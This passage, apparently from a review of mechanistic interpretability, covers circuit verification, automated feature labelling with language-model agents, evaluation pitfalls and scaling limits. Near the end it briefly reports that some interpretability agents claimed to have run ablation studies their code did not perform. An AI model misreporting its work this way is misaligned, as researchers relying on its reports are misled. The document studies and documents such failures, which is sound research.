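All these tests use a finite sample of inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that a circuit matches a network on every input in a small region. They take a few test images and include every image that differs from one of them by at most $\epsilon$ at each pixel. For an image classifier, the proof guarantees that

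$$|f_G(z)_k - f_C(z)_k| \le \delta$$

for every image $z$ in the region. Here $f_G(z)_k$ and $f_C(z)_k$ are the logits that the network and the circuit give to the correct class $k$, and $\delta$ is the permitted difference. In the main test on handwritten digits, $\epsilon$ was 0.01 and $\delta$ was 2.

This first guarantee applies when the ablated parts are set to zero. A second one keeps the input fixed and covers every set of values that the ablated parts could take on inputs in the region, because a circuit may work with one choice of replacement values and fail with a slightly different one.

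Hadad and colleagues obtain a proof by joining the network and the circuit into one larger network and passing it to a verifier called α,β-CROWN. The verifier bounds how far the two outputs can differ anywhere in the region. If the bounds are too loose, it divides the problem into smaller cases. The search works backwards through the network, much like ACDC, but deletes a component only when the verifier proves that the remaining circuit still meets the condition.

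The table compares the verified search with an ordinary one that checks only the sampled images. "Ordinary circuits that hold" is the share of circuits from the ordinary search that also meet the condition throughout the region, as all circuits from the verified search do.

| Network's task | Components | Ordinary circuits that hold | Mean size, ordinary | Mean size, verified | Mean time, verified |
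|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Everyday objects | 72 filters | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Steering on a runway | 8 filters | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The ordinary searches took less than a second on average. Obtaining the guarantee took much longer in these networks, but the verified circuits were only slightly larger.

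Hadad and colleagues also distinguish several kinds of minimality. Suppose three components compute $x_2$, $x_1$ and $x_1$, and the network combines them with XOR. The two copies of $x_1$ cancel, so the output is $x_2$. Removing only one copy breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves a correct circuit with one component, which testing components one at a time would miss.

They prove that a single greedy pass avoids the problem if adding components can never make a faithful circuit unfaithful. Their two guarantees together have this property under certain conditions, but ordinary faithfulness scores don't, because adding a component such as a negative name mover can pull a circuit's output away from the model's.

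Minimality still doesn't make a circuit unique. Suppose the network also has a component that computes $x_1$ XOR $x_2$. Combining its output with one copy of $x_1$ gives $x_2$. This two-component circuit works and fails if either component is removed, even though $x_2$ alone also works. Finding the smallest circuit is intractable in the worst case.

The method is also far from ready for language models. GPT-2 small has 156 attention heads and MLP layers in total, while the largest network tested has 72 components. Small regions suit images better than text, because most points near a prompt's token vectors correspond to no actual text, and a reworded prompt could lie well outside the region.

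### One circuit or a set of circuits

If several circuits explain the same behavior, researchers could add criteria until only one remains. The simplest is to choose the smallest circuit, but one extra node is a weak reason to reject a circuit that implements a different algorithm. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* suggests a stricter requirement from the theory of causal abstraction, under which an explanation must account for all of a network's internal states and justify every part it leaves out. This would catch many mistakes but might still leave several explanations, much as the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics start from different quantities and make identical predictions.

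The alternative is to report all the circuits the search returns. Méloux and colleagues suggest treating circuits from resampled data as a rough distribution over possible circuits, and Makou and colleagues recommend keeping the edges that most runs select. Combining circuits this way works well when they are interchangeable versions of one mechanism, as they seem to be in the copying task, but badly when they represent incompatible algorithms. For example, a majority vote between two ways of computing XOR may produce a circuit that implements neither.

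Whether finding one circuit is enough also depends on the purpose. A circuit that works on new prompts may be enough to predict a model's answers, but disabling it may not stop the behaviour if other parts of the model can take over.

For language models, reporting the set of candidate circuits is a better default than reporting only one. Repeating a search is feasible, no known criterion reliably selects a single circuit, and reporting only one could hide real redundancy in the model. To claim a unique mechanism, researchers should then look for an experiment where the remaining explanations predict different results.

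Before relying on a circuit, it is worth doing the following:

1. Ablate the whole circuit and check that the behaviour disappears, using more than one kind of ablation.
2. Remove its edges singly and in groups to find any that it doesn't need.
3. Score it with only the selected edges intact.
4. Repeat the search on resampled prompts, at least 100 times with a fast method or three times with a slow one, and report the overlap.
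5. Change the settings and the counterfactual prompts within reason.
6. Run circuits from different conditions on one another's prompts before claiming that they use different mechanisms.
7. Report which edges most runs share and how well those edges reproduce the behaviour by themselves.

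## Explaining what the components do with language-model agents

Localising a circuit gives a list of the components and edges that matter. Even if the circuit is faithful, necessary and stable, researchers still have to work out what each component does. Wang and colleagues did this by hand for the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit. Researchers are now trying to automate this work with language models, including agents, which can run code and choose their next step based on the results.

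### Labelling one feature

Labelling a single neuron or feature is the simpler case. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* introduced a procedure that much later work follows:

1. GPT-4 reads passages that activate a neuron and writes a short description of what they have in common.
2. GPT-4 then sees only the description and predicts how active the neuron will be on each token of some passages.
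3. Software scores the description by the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

OpenAI used GPT-4 to write and score descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in the largest version of GPT-2. More than 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) reports an audit of the top 0.6% of neurons, as ranked by GPT-4's scores. These neurons fired in 64% of the cases where their descriptions implied they should, and the descriptions covered only half of the cases in which the neurons fired. Interventions gave no evidence that the neurons had a causal role in how the model handled the concepts described.

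Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) produce far more features than anyone could label by hand. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3.1 70B label each feature from 40 short passages with the activating tokens marked. They estimated that this would cost $200 per million features. If the model sees only the passages with the strongest activations, its label tends to be too narrow, but passages sampled from the whole range of activation strengths can make the label too vague.

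Paulo and colleagues also introduced scores that take less compute. In detection, a language model reads the label and decides which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, it decides whether the tokens marked in a passage are the ones that activate the feature. A label that gives the right word but the wrong context can score well on fuzzing and badly on detection.

These scores are less reliable than they appear. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), van der Ben, Roch and colleagues repeated the procedure with different texts, samples and wordings, using Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini to write the labels. For features in Pythia-160M, the random choice of passages accounted for 59% of the variation in the original correlation score, while the design of the SAE accounted for less than 7%. Average scores stayed fairly stable, but on three of the four scores tested, the top ten features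 in one sample overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as chance would predict. A high score from one run is therefore a poor reason to choose one feature over another.

An agent can also test its label for a feature. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), the agent writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, then revises the label when these predictions fail. It corrected one label about "knowledge and understanding" in discussions of technology because the feature mainly responded to informal French.

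A revised label ranked above the original for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude Sonnet 4. But the ranking compared each original with up to four revisions. If all five labels were equally good, a revision would come first 80% of the time, so these figures are weak evidence that revision helps, and the French example is more persuasive.

### What a component receives and what it affects

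As with the two features for "green", the passages that activate a neuron do not show how it affects later computation. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops, which might signal that the next word needs a capital letter or add one to a count of sentences. Explaining the neuron's role in a circuit requires knowing which of these it does.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, therefore describe each neuron by its connections to the prompt and to the answer. For a neuron with activation $m$, they compute

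$$a_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i}, \qquad c_j = m\,\frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial m},$$

where $x_i$ is the vector of input token $i$ and $\ell_j$ is the logit of a possible next token $j$. The first quantity estimates how much each earlier token contributed to the neuron's activation, and the second how much the neuron contributed to each possible answer.

These connections often span many tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, the eight preceding tokens were enough to account for a neuron's activity only in the first three layers. More than half the time, the first-layer neuron that contributed most to a prediction was at an earlier token. Looking only at the token where a neuron fires would miss much of what it does.

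ADAG groups neurons only if they have similar inputs and similar effects. Suppose two neurons respond to the same words, but one raises the logit of "Austin" and the other lowers it. Their input similarity might be 0.9 and their output similarity −0.9. ADAG treats the negative value as zero and takes the harmonic mean of the two similarities, so the combined similarity is zero and the neurons are not grouped together.

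Language models then describe the groups. Arora and colleagues compared these descriptions with an expert's for eight groups of neurons that people had assembled for the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. A fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B described the inputs about as well as the expert, with an average score of 0.77 against 0.78. Claude Haiku 4.5 described the outputs better than the expert, with 0.81 against 0.65. The models had an advantage, because software chose the best of 20 drafts with the same scoring method used in the comparison.

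Interventions supported some of the labels. When Arora and colleagues turned off the group labelled "Dallas Texas", the probability of "Austin" fell from 96.5% to 52.7% and that of "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. Turning off most of the other groups had little effect on the top answers. The researchers chose the number of groups, 64, by hand.

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, tried an even simpler method. GPT-5 mini read descriptions of the features in an attribution graph and sorted them into groups. Doing this by hand takes a researcher one or two hours per graph, while GPT-5 mini did it for about 5 to 60 cents. In Gemma 2 2B's graphs for 100 questions like the Dallas one, GPT-5 mini found a group for the intermediate state or country 97 times. Turning these groups off made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely.

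The same method produced labels too coarse to explain how the model adds numbers. It ignores the layers, the token positions and the connections between features. That may not matter much for the "Texas" feature, because the passages that activate it reveal its subject. A feature's role in adding numbers is harder to guess from its passages.

Patel and colleagues also used the method to look for graphs worth studying. They labelled 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia sentences, used GPT-5.4 to select ten, and judged two interesting. One sentence broke off at "the highway begins to follow the North", and the model continued with "Fork". Features about rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water, which suggests that the model was already preparing to name a river.

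Someone with a specific question may not need a label for every group. In *Circuit Oracle*, Tan, Kabir and colleagues (2026) built a team of agents that answers questions by following connections through an attribution graph. In one test, the agents had to detect whether a probe relied on spurious features, such as a clue that often accompanies the concept. In another, they had to uncover knowledge that a model had been fine-tuned to conceal. Circuit Oracle matched or beat task-specific methods that did not use the graph. This is promising for audits, but a correct answer does not show that the agents understood the circuit. Where Circuit Oracle only matched the other methods, the result is also no evidence that the graph helped.

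### An agent that runs its own experiments

HYVE, short for Hypothesize, Validate, Explain, starts with a known circuit and explains one component at a time. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) introduced it in June 2026 in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* It works in a loop:

1. Observe: the agent plans what to measure, writes Python code to inspect attention patterns or activations, and summarises the results.
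2. Hypothesise: it proposes a role for the component.
3. Validate: it plans an ablation or another intervention, specifies which results would support or refute the hypothesis, runs the code and decides. If the results refute the hypothesis, it returns to the second step with that information.

The agent gets up to three rounds per component. If none succeeds, it keeps its last hypothesis as a tentative explanation. After going through the whole circuit, it assigns each component one of five role tags, writes a description of each role and infers what task the circuit performs. It does not see the tags until this stage, so they cannot restrict its hypotheses.

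Khan and colleagues used 84 circuits from InterpBench, the collection of transformers trained to follow known programs, so that they would know the right answers. They labelled all 163 components by tracing each one back to its program. For example, one model computes what proportion of the symbols so far are an "x". Its MLP layer is an "indicator" that detects each "x", and an attention head is an "aggregator" that calculates the running proportion. The researchers left out the IOI models because an agent might have memorized the published explanation.

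| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role tags | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct overall task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code calls without an error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The tag scores look better than they are because 72 of the 163 components are "mappers", so an agent that always answered "mapper" would score 44%. The descriptions are a harder test. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each graded them as wrong (0), partly right (0.5) or right (1), and Khan and colleagues kept the lower grade. Because partly right descriptions earn half credit, an average of 0.59 could mean that fewer than 59% were fully right. On a sample of 17 components, these grades agreed well with human judges' grades.

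The overall task is easier to guess, because the agent also sees five examples of the model's inputs and outputs. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general coding agent, which ran on the same Claude Sonnet 4.6 but without HYVE's fixed steps. It identified the task as often as HYVE did, about 77% of the time. But it intervened on the model in only 15 of the 31 cases and never loaded the model in four, so a correct task description is poor evidence that an agent has worked out the circuit.

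Validation helped somewhat. Without it, HYVE's score for the overall task fell by 1 to 14 percentage points, depending on the language model, and the quality of its descriptions fell by at most 0.07. Even when a description is already correct, validation provides evidence for it, a benefit these scores don't measure.

### Where HYVE went wrong

The stronger models rarely failed at forming a hypothesis. On the 17-component sample, human judges scored each hypothesis from 0 to 2 for how well it followed from the agent's observations. The three proprietary models averaged 1.94. Qwen3-Coder averaged 1.41 because it often added details that its observations did not support.

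Designing a test was harder. GPT-5.4 averaged 1.71 out of 2 for the soundness of its plans, Gemini 3.1 Pro 1.41 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 1.24. One hypothesis was that an MLP layer detected spam by gathering information from previous tokens, which an MLP layer cannot do by itself because it processes each position separately. The plan was to patch the layer and ablate one neuron. This would test whether the layer mattered for detecting spam, but not whether it gathered information from previous tokens. The layer actually recognised individual spam words.

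GPT-5.4 had the best plans, but almost half of its attempts to run code ended in an error, and it left more components unresolved than the other two proprietary models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran its code reliably, but its tests were weaker. Most of the errors were ordinary programming mistakes, such as using arrays of the wrong shape, misusing the interpretability library or forgetting the extra token at the start of a prompt. Better helper software could prevent many of these, but it would not fix a test that leaves out part of the hypothesis.

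Khan and colleagues also tested HYVE on a naturally trained model, Llama-3-8B, using a published circuit for adding three numbers. They chose ten components, including some that look important because their outputs correlate with the answer, even though removing them has little effect. Three people rated the agent's descriptions against roles that the researchers had established with interventions.

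| Language model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the best descriptions of the small circuits but did worst here, often mistaking a correlation with the answer for a causal role. Claude's result is encouraging, especially because the circuit was published after Claude's reported training cutoff. But ten components from one circuit are too few to predict how the agent would do on another. HYVE also started with the circuit already found, so these results don't measure how well agents can find circuits.

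### The trouble with published answers

Most natural models have no program to check an explanation against, so researchers often compare agents' explanations with published human work. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (March 2026), Haklay, Prakash and colleagues investigated whether this comparison can be trusted. They tested an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 on six published circuits, including IOI in two models, the greater-than task, and a 64-head circuit in LLaMA-7B that tracks which object is in which box.

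The agent could inspect attention patterns, patch activations and use the logit lens, which converts an intermediate vector into the predictions the model would make if it stopped there. It proposed three to five hypotheses at a time and chose experiments to distinguish between them. It made 6,382 tool calls, or about 14 per component analysis. Claude Opus 4.1 then grouped the components by function, and GPT-5 matched the explanations to the published ones.

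For comparison, Haklay and colleagues gave the same Claude model the results of a fixed set of experiments in a single prompt. Both systems matched the published explanations fairly well, but the agent had no consistent advantage despite its extra experiments.

The experiments may still have been useful. The agent tested its ideas on prompts unlike the originals, for example by replacing people with a company and a client to see whether a head still found the recipient. A head's behaviour on such prompts can reveal more about its function than the original data does. But an evaluation that only compares the final explanation with a published one does not measure the value of these experiments.

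The agent may also have memorised some of the answers. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the IOI circuit, it listed specific heads and their functions from memory, without any experiments. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of having memorised the circuit. This was easy to miss because Claude did not mention recognising the task during the analysis, usually avoided the paper's terms, and did not reproduce the published explanation perfectly.

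Claude could still guess at circuits it showed no sign of having memorised. It proposed an algorithm for tracking objects in boxes that resembled the published one, again without running any experiments. A prompt such as "The apple is in box C … Box C contains the" suggests most of the steps, which are to find the matching box and then retrieve its contents.

To separate memory from evidence, Haklay and colleagues mixed each experimental result on the IOI task with a scrambled version of itself:

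$$(1-\alpha)\times\text{original result} + \alpha\times\text{scrambled result}.$$

The results are correct at $\alpha = 0$ and entirely scrambled at $\alpha = 1$. A system that relied only on memory would do equally well at both. Performance changed little at moderate noise but dropped sharply above $\alpha = 0.7$, so memory alone can't explain the scores. The stability at lower noise is harder to interpret, because Claude may have remembered the answer or recovered it from the noisy results.

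The published explanations may be wrong or incomplete. Earlier researchers had called one head in Pythia-160M's IOI circuit a "previous-token" head, but the agent did not consistently find that pattern. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 passages of ordinary text and found that it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. The label is therefore doubtful as a general description, though the head could still behave this way more reliably on IOI prompts, which the label was originally meant to describe. An agent that reported the inconsistency would score lower for disagreeing with the paper.

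### Swapping components instead of comparing words

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no published explanation. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's predictions. They first swap the weights that control where the heads attend, and then separately those that control what the heads write. The distance between heads $h_1$ and $h_2$ is

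$$d(h_1,h_2)=\frac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{J_{\text{attend}}}+\sqrt{J_{\text{write}}}\right),$$

where each $J$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's predictions before and after one of the swaps. This divergence is zero if the predictions are identical.

A good grouping should put heads close to the others in their group and far from the rest. The silhouette score measures this for each head as

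$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

where $a$ is its average distance to its own group and $b$ is its average distance to the nearest other group. With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.4$, the score is 0.75. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own. The table gives the average score for each grouping.

| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, mean | Single prompt, mean |
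|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms, GPT-2 small | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects, GPT-2 Medium | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes, LLaMA-7B | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems did better than random grouping but usually worse than the human researchers. Results varied a lot between runs. On acronyms, the best run of each system scored 0.30, well above the published grouping. The test could therefore help someone choose among several runs. In four of the five circuits, groupings with higher silhouette scores tended to agree more with the published groups, but for IOI in Pythia-160M there was almost no relationship.

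The score measures only how well the agent groups the heads, so an agent could correctly put all the name movers together and still describe their function wrongly. Swapping can also mislead, because two heads with little effect on the output will look interchangeable whatever they do. Even when two heads have the same function, they may use different directions in the residual stream, so that exchanging their weights breaks the model. Haklay and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept, and it covers only attention heads.

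### Tests with newer models

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, September 2026) tested ten newer agents, including ones based on Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. The agents had to find one feature for a given concept among 131,072 features in a layer of Gemma 2 9B. This is simpler than explaining a circuit, but the agents still had to design informative comparisons and interpret the results.

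Some agents tested their candidate features well. While looking for a feature for cats, Claude Opus 5 found one with an activation of about 33 on sentences about cats. It then tried "Copycat killer", which gave 44, and "Catalytic converter", which gave 25. The feature was detecting the letters "cat", so the agent rejected it and found a better one.

On another task, the same model misread its own measurements. It compared a Portuguese sentence with its English and Spanish translations and submitted a feature that was more active on the English version (4.50) than on the Portuguese (3.81). An agent based on GLM-5.2 made a similar mistake with a feature for clinical symptoms. The feature fired strongly on a medical history with no symptoms, but the agent dismissed this as negligible.

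Among the agents, Kimi K3 chose the features that best separated texts with the concept from texts without it, scoring 92.9 out of 100, compared with 98.9 for reference features chosen by experts. The best agent at steering, based on Grok 4.6, scored 31.5, compared with 57.8 for the experts' features. The steering comparison is somewhat unfair because the agents could measure activations but could not try steering before submitting a feature, while some of the expert features came from a public list of features already used for steering. The misread measurements are stronger evidence of a weakness, because the agents had all the information they needed.

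More specialised tools may not solve this. Barez and colleagues report that activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, have not clearly improved interpretability agents' work.

Agents can also misreport what they did. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, describes agents that reported running ablation studies when their code showed otherwise. The speaker's system, MechEvalAgent, checks whether an agent followed its plan, whether its experiments give the same results when rerun, and whether its findings extend to new cases. Agents also do this checking, and the speaker concedes that the tools to evaluate them do not yet exist.

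## Which steps still need people, and why

Language-model agents can now run many of the experiments in a circuit study and suggest what the circuit's parts do. People still make most of the decisions at the beginning and end of the study.

| Step | Status | What software does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the behaviour | Partly automated | Groups passages that the model seems to process alike | Decide which behaviours matter and what each group has in common |
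| Build counterfactual prompts | Manual | Fills in templates; some methods need no counterfactuals | Decide what should differ between the two prompts |
| Choose the units | Manual | Trains dictionaries of features | Choose between heads, neurons and features |
| Select the edges | Automated | Scores the edges and removes the weak ones | Set a threshold or a circuit size |
| Test the circuit | Partly automated | Runs ablations and repeats searches | Choose the tests and judge which failures matter |
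| Explain the components | Partly automated | Labels features, proposes roles and tests them | Check that each test fits its hypothesis |
| Decide that the account is complete | Manual | Nothing reliable | Judge what the account leaves out |

Selecting edges is the easiest step to automate because a program can optimise a numerical score and test each choice with one run of the model. People still have to judge whether a behaviour is worth studying and whether an explanation is complete, because nobody has a comparable score for either. Even for edges, no program is guaranteed to find the best circuit quickly.

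### What complexity theory rules out

Adolfi and colleagues turned researchers' questions about circuits into exact search problems and worked out how the time to solve each one grows with network size. They studied MLP networks, which also form part of every transformer. In the table, each search is for a given network, and $k$ is a limit on the number of neurons.

| Search | What it has to find | Difficulty |
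|---|---|---|
| Small sufficient circuit | At most $k$ neurons that give the network's output by themselves | Intractable |
| Ablation | At most $k$ neurons whose removal changes the output | Intractable |
| Clamping | At most $k$ neurons that change the output when held at a chosen value | Intractable |
| Patching | At most $k$ neurons that switch the output when they take their values from another input | Intractable |
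| Small necessary circuit | At most $k$ neurons that overlap with every sufficient circuit | Intractable |
| Quasi-minimal circuit | A sufficient circuit with at least one neuron it cannot lose | Tractable |
| Concept neurons | Neurons that are active on one set of inputs and inactive on another | Tractable |

"Intractable" means that no algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size, assuming P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe. Searching for a circuit that works on every input is harder still, because checking a proposed circuit requires ruling out a counterexample among all possible inputs, rather than running it once on a single input.

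Many of these searches stay hard even when the network has few layers. For many of them, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an answer within a fixed number of neurons of the best one, or a correct answer with high probability.

A quasi-minimal circuit is easy to find because only one of its parts has to be indispensable. Suppose we delete a network's parts one at a time in any fixed order. The full network works and the empty one doesn't, so at some point a single deletion breaks the circuit. Testing the network with half the parts deleted shows which half of the list contains such a deletion, and we can keep halving until we find it. With 32,000 parts, this takes about 15 tests. But the resulting circuit could include nearly the whole network, since its other parts don't have to be necessary.

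According to Hadad and colleagues, a single greedy pass, like the one ACDC makes, takes one test per part, but in general it is only guaranteed to reach a quasi-minimal circuit at some point during the pass. Meeting the stronger requirement that every remaining part be indispensable by repeating the pass could take about 512 million tests for 32,000 parts, and a smaller circuit might still exist.

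Finding concept neurons requires running the model once per input and making a simple comparison for each neuron. This is the clearest formal difference between locating a concept and finding a circuit, but it applies only if single neurons represent the concept.

These results describe the worst case. Theorists prove that a search is hard by building networks that encode a problem already known to be hard, and a network trained on text may be very different from these. Logic solvers often handle industrial problems with millions of variables, even though the general problem is intractable. Adolfi and colleagues also show how to translate some circuit searches into forms that existing solvers can handle.

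A heuristic that does well on one model may not do well on the next, and its performance is hard to judge even on the first. In Khadka's tests, ACDC found an 84-edge circuit for greater-than prompts, but nobody knows whether the smallest faithful circuit has 80 edges or 20. The complexity results are therefore a good reason to distrust claims that a circuit is the smallest possible or works on every input. They explain less well why people are still involved, because a circuit can be useful without being the smallest.

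### What grows with the model

In a model with $L$ layers of $H$ heads, each head has three inputs (query, key and value), and each input can read from about half of the other heads on average. The number of edges is therefore roughly

$$E \approx \tfrac{3}{2}\,H^2L^2.$$

This gives 31,000 edges for GPT-2 small and 3.8 million for CodeLlama-13B, both close to the actual counts. A model with 80 layers of 64 heads would have about 39 million. Bhaskar and colleagues described earlier searches as either inefficient or inaccurate. The table shows how far different approaches have got.

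| Approach | Largest model searched | Behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Search with proofs (Hadad and colleagues) | An image network with 72 filters | Recognising objects |
| By hand (Wang and colleagues) | GPT-2 small, 124 million parameters | IOI |
| UGS (Mueller and colleagues) | Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion | IOI |
| ACDC (Makou and colleagues) | Pythia-1.4B | Copying a word, subject–verb agreement |
| EAP-IG (Mueller and colleagues) | Llama-3.1 8B | IOI, multiple-choice and science questions |
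| Neuron circuits (Arora and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B | Subject–verb agreement, state capitals |
| Edge Pruning (Bhaskar and colleagues) | CodeLlama-13B | Evaluating "true or false" expressions |
| Attribution graphs (Lindsey and colleagues) | Claude 3.5 Haiku, size unpublished | Capitals, addition, recognising famous people |

All the language-model circuits in the table explain the choice of a single token. A model that writes a program makes thousands of such choices, and a graph for each one would not together explain the program.

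Memory is often a tighter limit than time. In CodeLlama-13B, Edge Pruning stores about 1,640 separate component outputs for every token, each a vector of 5,120 numbers. At two bytes per number, a 100-token prompt takes about 1.7 gigabytes, not counting the memory needed to train the masks.

Methods that use features require training a dictionary first. Ameisen and colleagues used three times as many features for Claude 3.5 Haiku as for their 18-layer research model, yet the reconstruction error was nearly twice as high. Cross-layer transcoders grow especially fast because each feature needs a decoder vector for its own layer and every later one. In an 18-layer model with the same number of features in each layer, this averages 9.5 vectors per feature. Haiku's 30 million features also form up to 450 trillion pairs, which is why attribution graphs include only the features active on one prompt.

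One way to shorten a search is to merge related nodes into groups, then look inside only the promising groups. In 2026, researchers tried this on models as large as Llama-70B. They grouped transcoder features by how strongly the features influenced one another, and used a small neural network to choose which groups to look inside. The worst-case running time grows as $n^2 \log n$ for $n$ nodes, instead of doubling with every added node. On modular arithmetic, the circuits had 49 to 347 nodes and preserved 91% of the behaviour.

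This doesn't contradict the hardness results, because the limit applies to a heuristic that can miss the best circuit. Merging can cause such misses, because opposite effects within a group can cancel out, just as an edge's scores at different positions can. The method also leaves out attention heads, and its transcoders leave 15–20% of the variance unexplained. It is a promising way to find circuits in large models, but a person still has to interpret a circuit of several hundred nodes.

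### From one prompt to the whole model

An attribution graph describes how the model processes one prompt. An account of the whole model would have to rely on something that stays the same across prompts. The virtual weights between features do, but superposition makes many of them misleading.

Suppose three features share a two-dimensional residual stream, with their directions 120 degrees apart, so that the dot product of any two directions is −0.5. A later unit that reads feature 1 also receives −0.5 times the strength of features 2 and 3, even if they have nothing to do with what the unit computes. Anthropic's team calls such a connection an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. The team first studied these weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, where it knew which circuit the network should have learned. A weight's effect on the prediction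 loss predicted whether it belonged to that circuit.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson looked for interference in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, trained on English text and code. They replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder and calculated all of the virtual weights, about 331 million, between tokens, positions, features and logits.

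After "ACETYLCHOLIN", the model should predict "E". The largest direct weight from the last token, "IN", promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Attention and the MLP layer promote other wrong tokens. "E" is the only continuation that gets a fairly high score from every path.

To find weights like the one for "utions", Turner and colleagues measured two things. A weight's effectiveness is how much it changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse:

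$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}_p(a)\big].$$

Here $a$ lists what the weight adds to each token's logit, $p$ gives the tokens' probabilities, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over a body of text. The result estimates the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the weight. If the weight changes only one logit, by an amount $a$, the variance is $p(1-p)a^2$ and the estimate is half of that. A large weight can have almost no effect if it promotes a token that is never plausible. Adding 1 to the logit of a token with a probability of 30% gives 0.105, while adding 5 to the logit of a token with a probability of one in a million gives only 0.0000125.

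A weight's helpfulness is how much the prediction loss rises when researchers remove it. If the loss falls instead, the weight is harmful. Measuring this for every weight takes too much computation even in this tiny model, so the researchers mostly used samples.

The "utions" weight was harmful, and about 1,000 times less effective than the most effective weights from the same token. Ranking the weights from "IN" by effectiveness moved "E" up to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often than "E" does. A weight's size isn't always misleading, though. The largest weights from a feature for Chinese text were helpful and promoted parts of Chinese characters.

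Effectiveness was worse at separating helpful weights from harmful ones. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, but helpful and harmful weights were mixed in the middle of the range. For one feature that responds to the ends of French words, the largest weights promoted Arabic characters. Ranking by effectiveness moved these weights down but left other harmful ones near the top.

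Someone also has to interpret the weights that remain, because ranking them doesn't explain what they do. One feature fired on line breaks in computer code, yet its direct weight from the line-break token was small and its strongest weights from other whitespace were negative. Turner and colleagues worked out that attention turns the feature on whenever the text looks like code, and the negative weights then stop it from firing on the wrong whitespace.

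Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But keeping only 1%, which is roughly the size of the original model, badly damaged the predictions. In a random sample of weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, which would be about 158 million in the whole model. Turner and colleagues estimate that preserving 90% of the total benefit would take about 2.4% of the weights, or 8 million, and preserving 99% would take 13.6%, or 45 million. These estimates don't account for the combined effect of removing many weights at once.

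Even a perfect filter for interference would leave more connections than the model has parameters. Turner and colleagues conclude that researchers need better units than tokens and transcoder features, perhaps ones that combine tokens by language or part of speech. Their result comes from one small model with a flawed transcoder. But a large model would have many more weights to sort, and the measures don't scale well.

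For some simple tasks, theory can supply better units. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) studied transformers without MLP layers on tasks such as finding an earlier word and copying what followed it. They proved that if training starts within a certain small family of weight settings, it stays there. Each coordinate of that family stands for an elementary action, such as looking one position back, so software can identify the learned circuit from the coordinates. These tasks are much more regular than ordinary text.

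### No score for a correct explanation

More computing power would ease the problems of scale, but programs would still lack a reliable target to optimise. Researchers can score how well a circuit reproduces a behaviour, how small it is and what happens when they remove it, but a circuit can do well on all three measures and still be the wrong explanation.

Wang and colleagues, for example, wanted the IOI circuit to be faithful, complete and minimal. A circuit $C$ of the model $M$ is complete if, for every set of parts $K$ in the circuit,

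$$F(C \setminus K) \approx F(M \setminus K),$$

where $F$ is the metric. In other words, damaging the circuit should have the same effect as damaging the model in the same place. The circuit is minimal if each of its parts makes a difference after the removal of some set of others.

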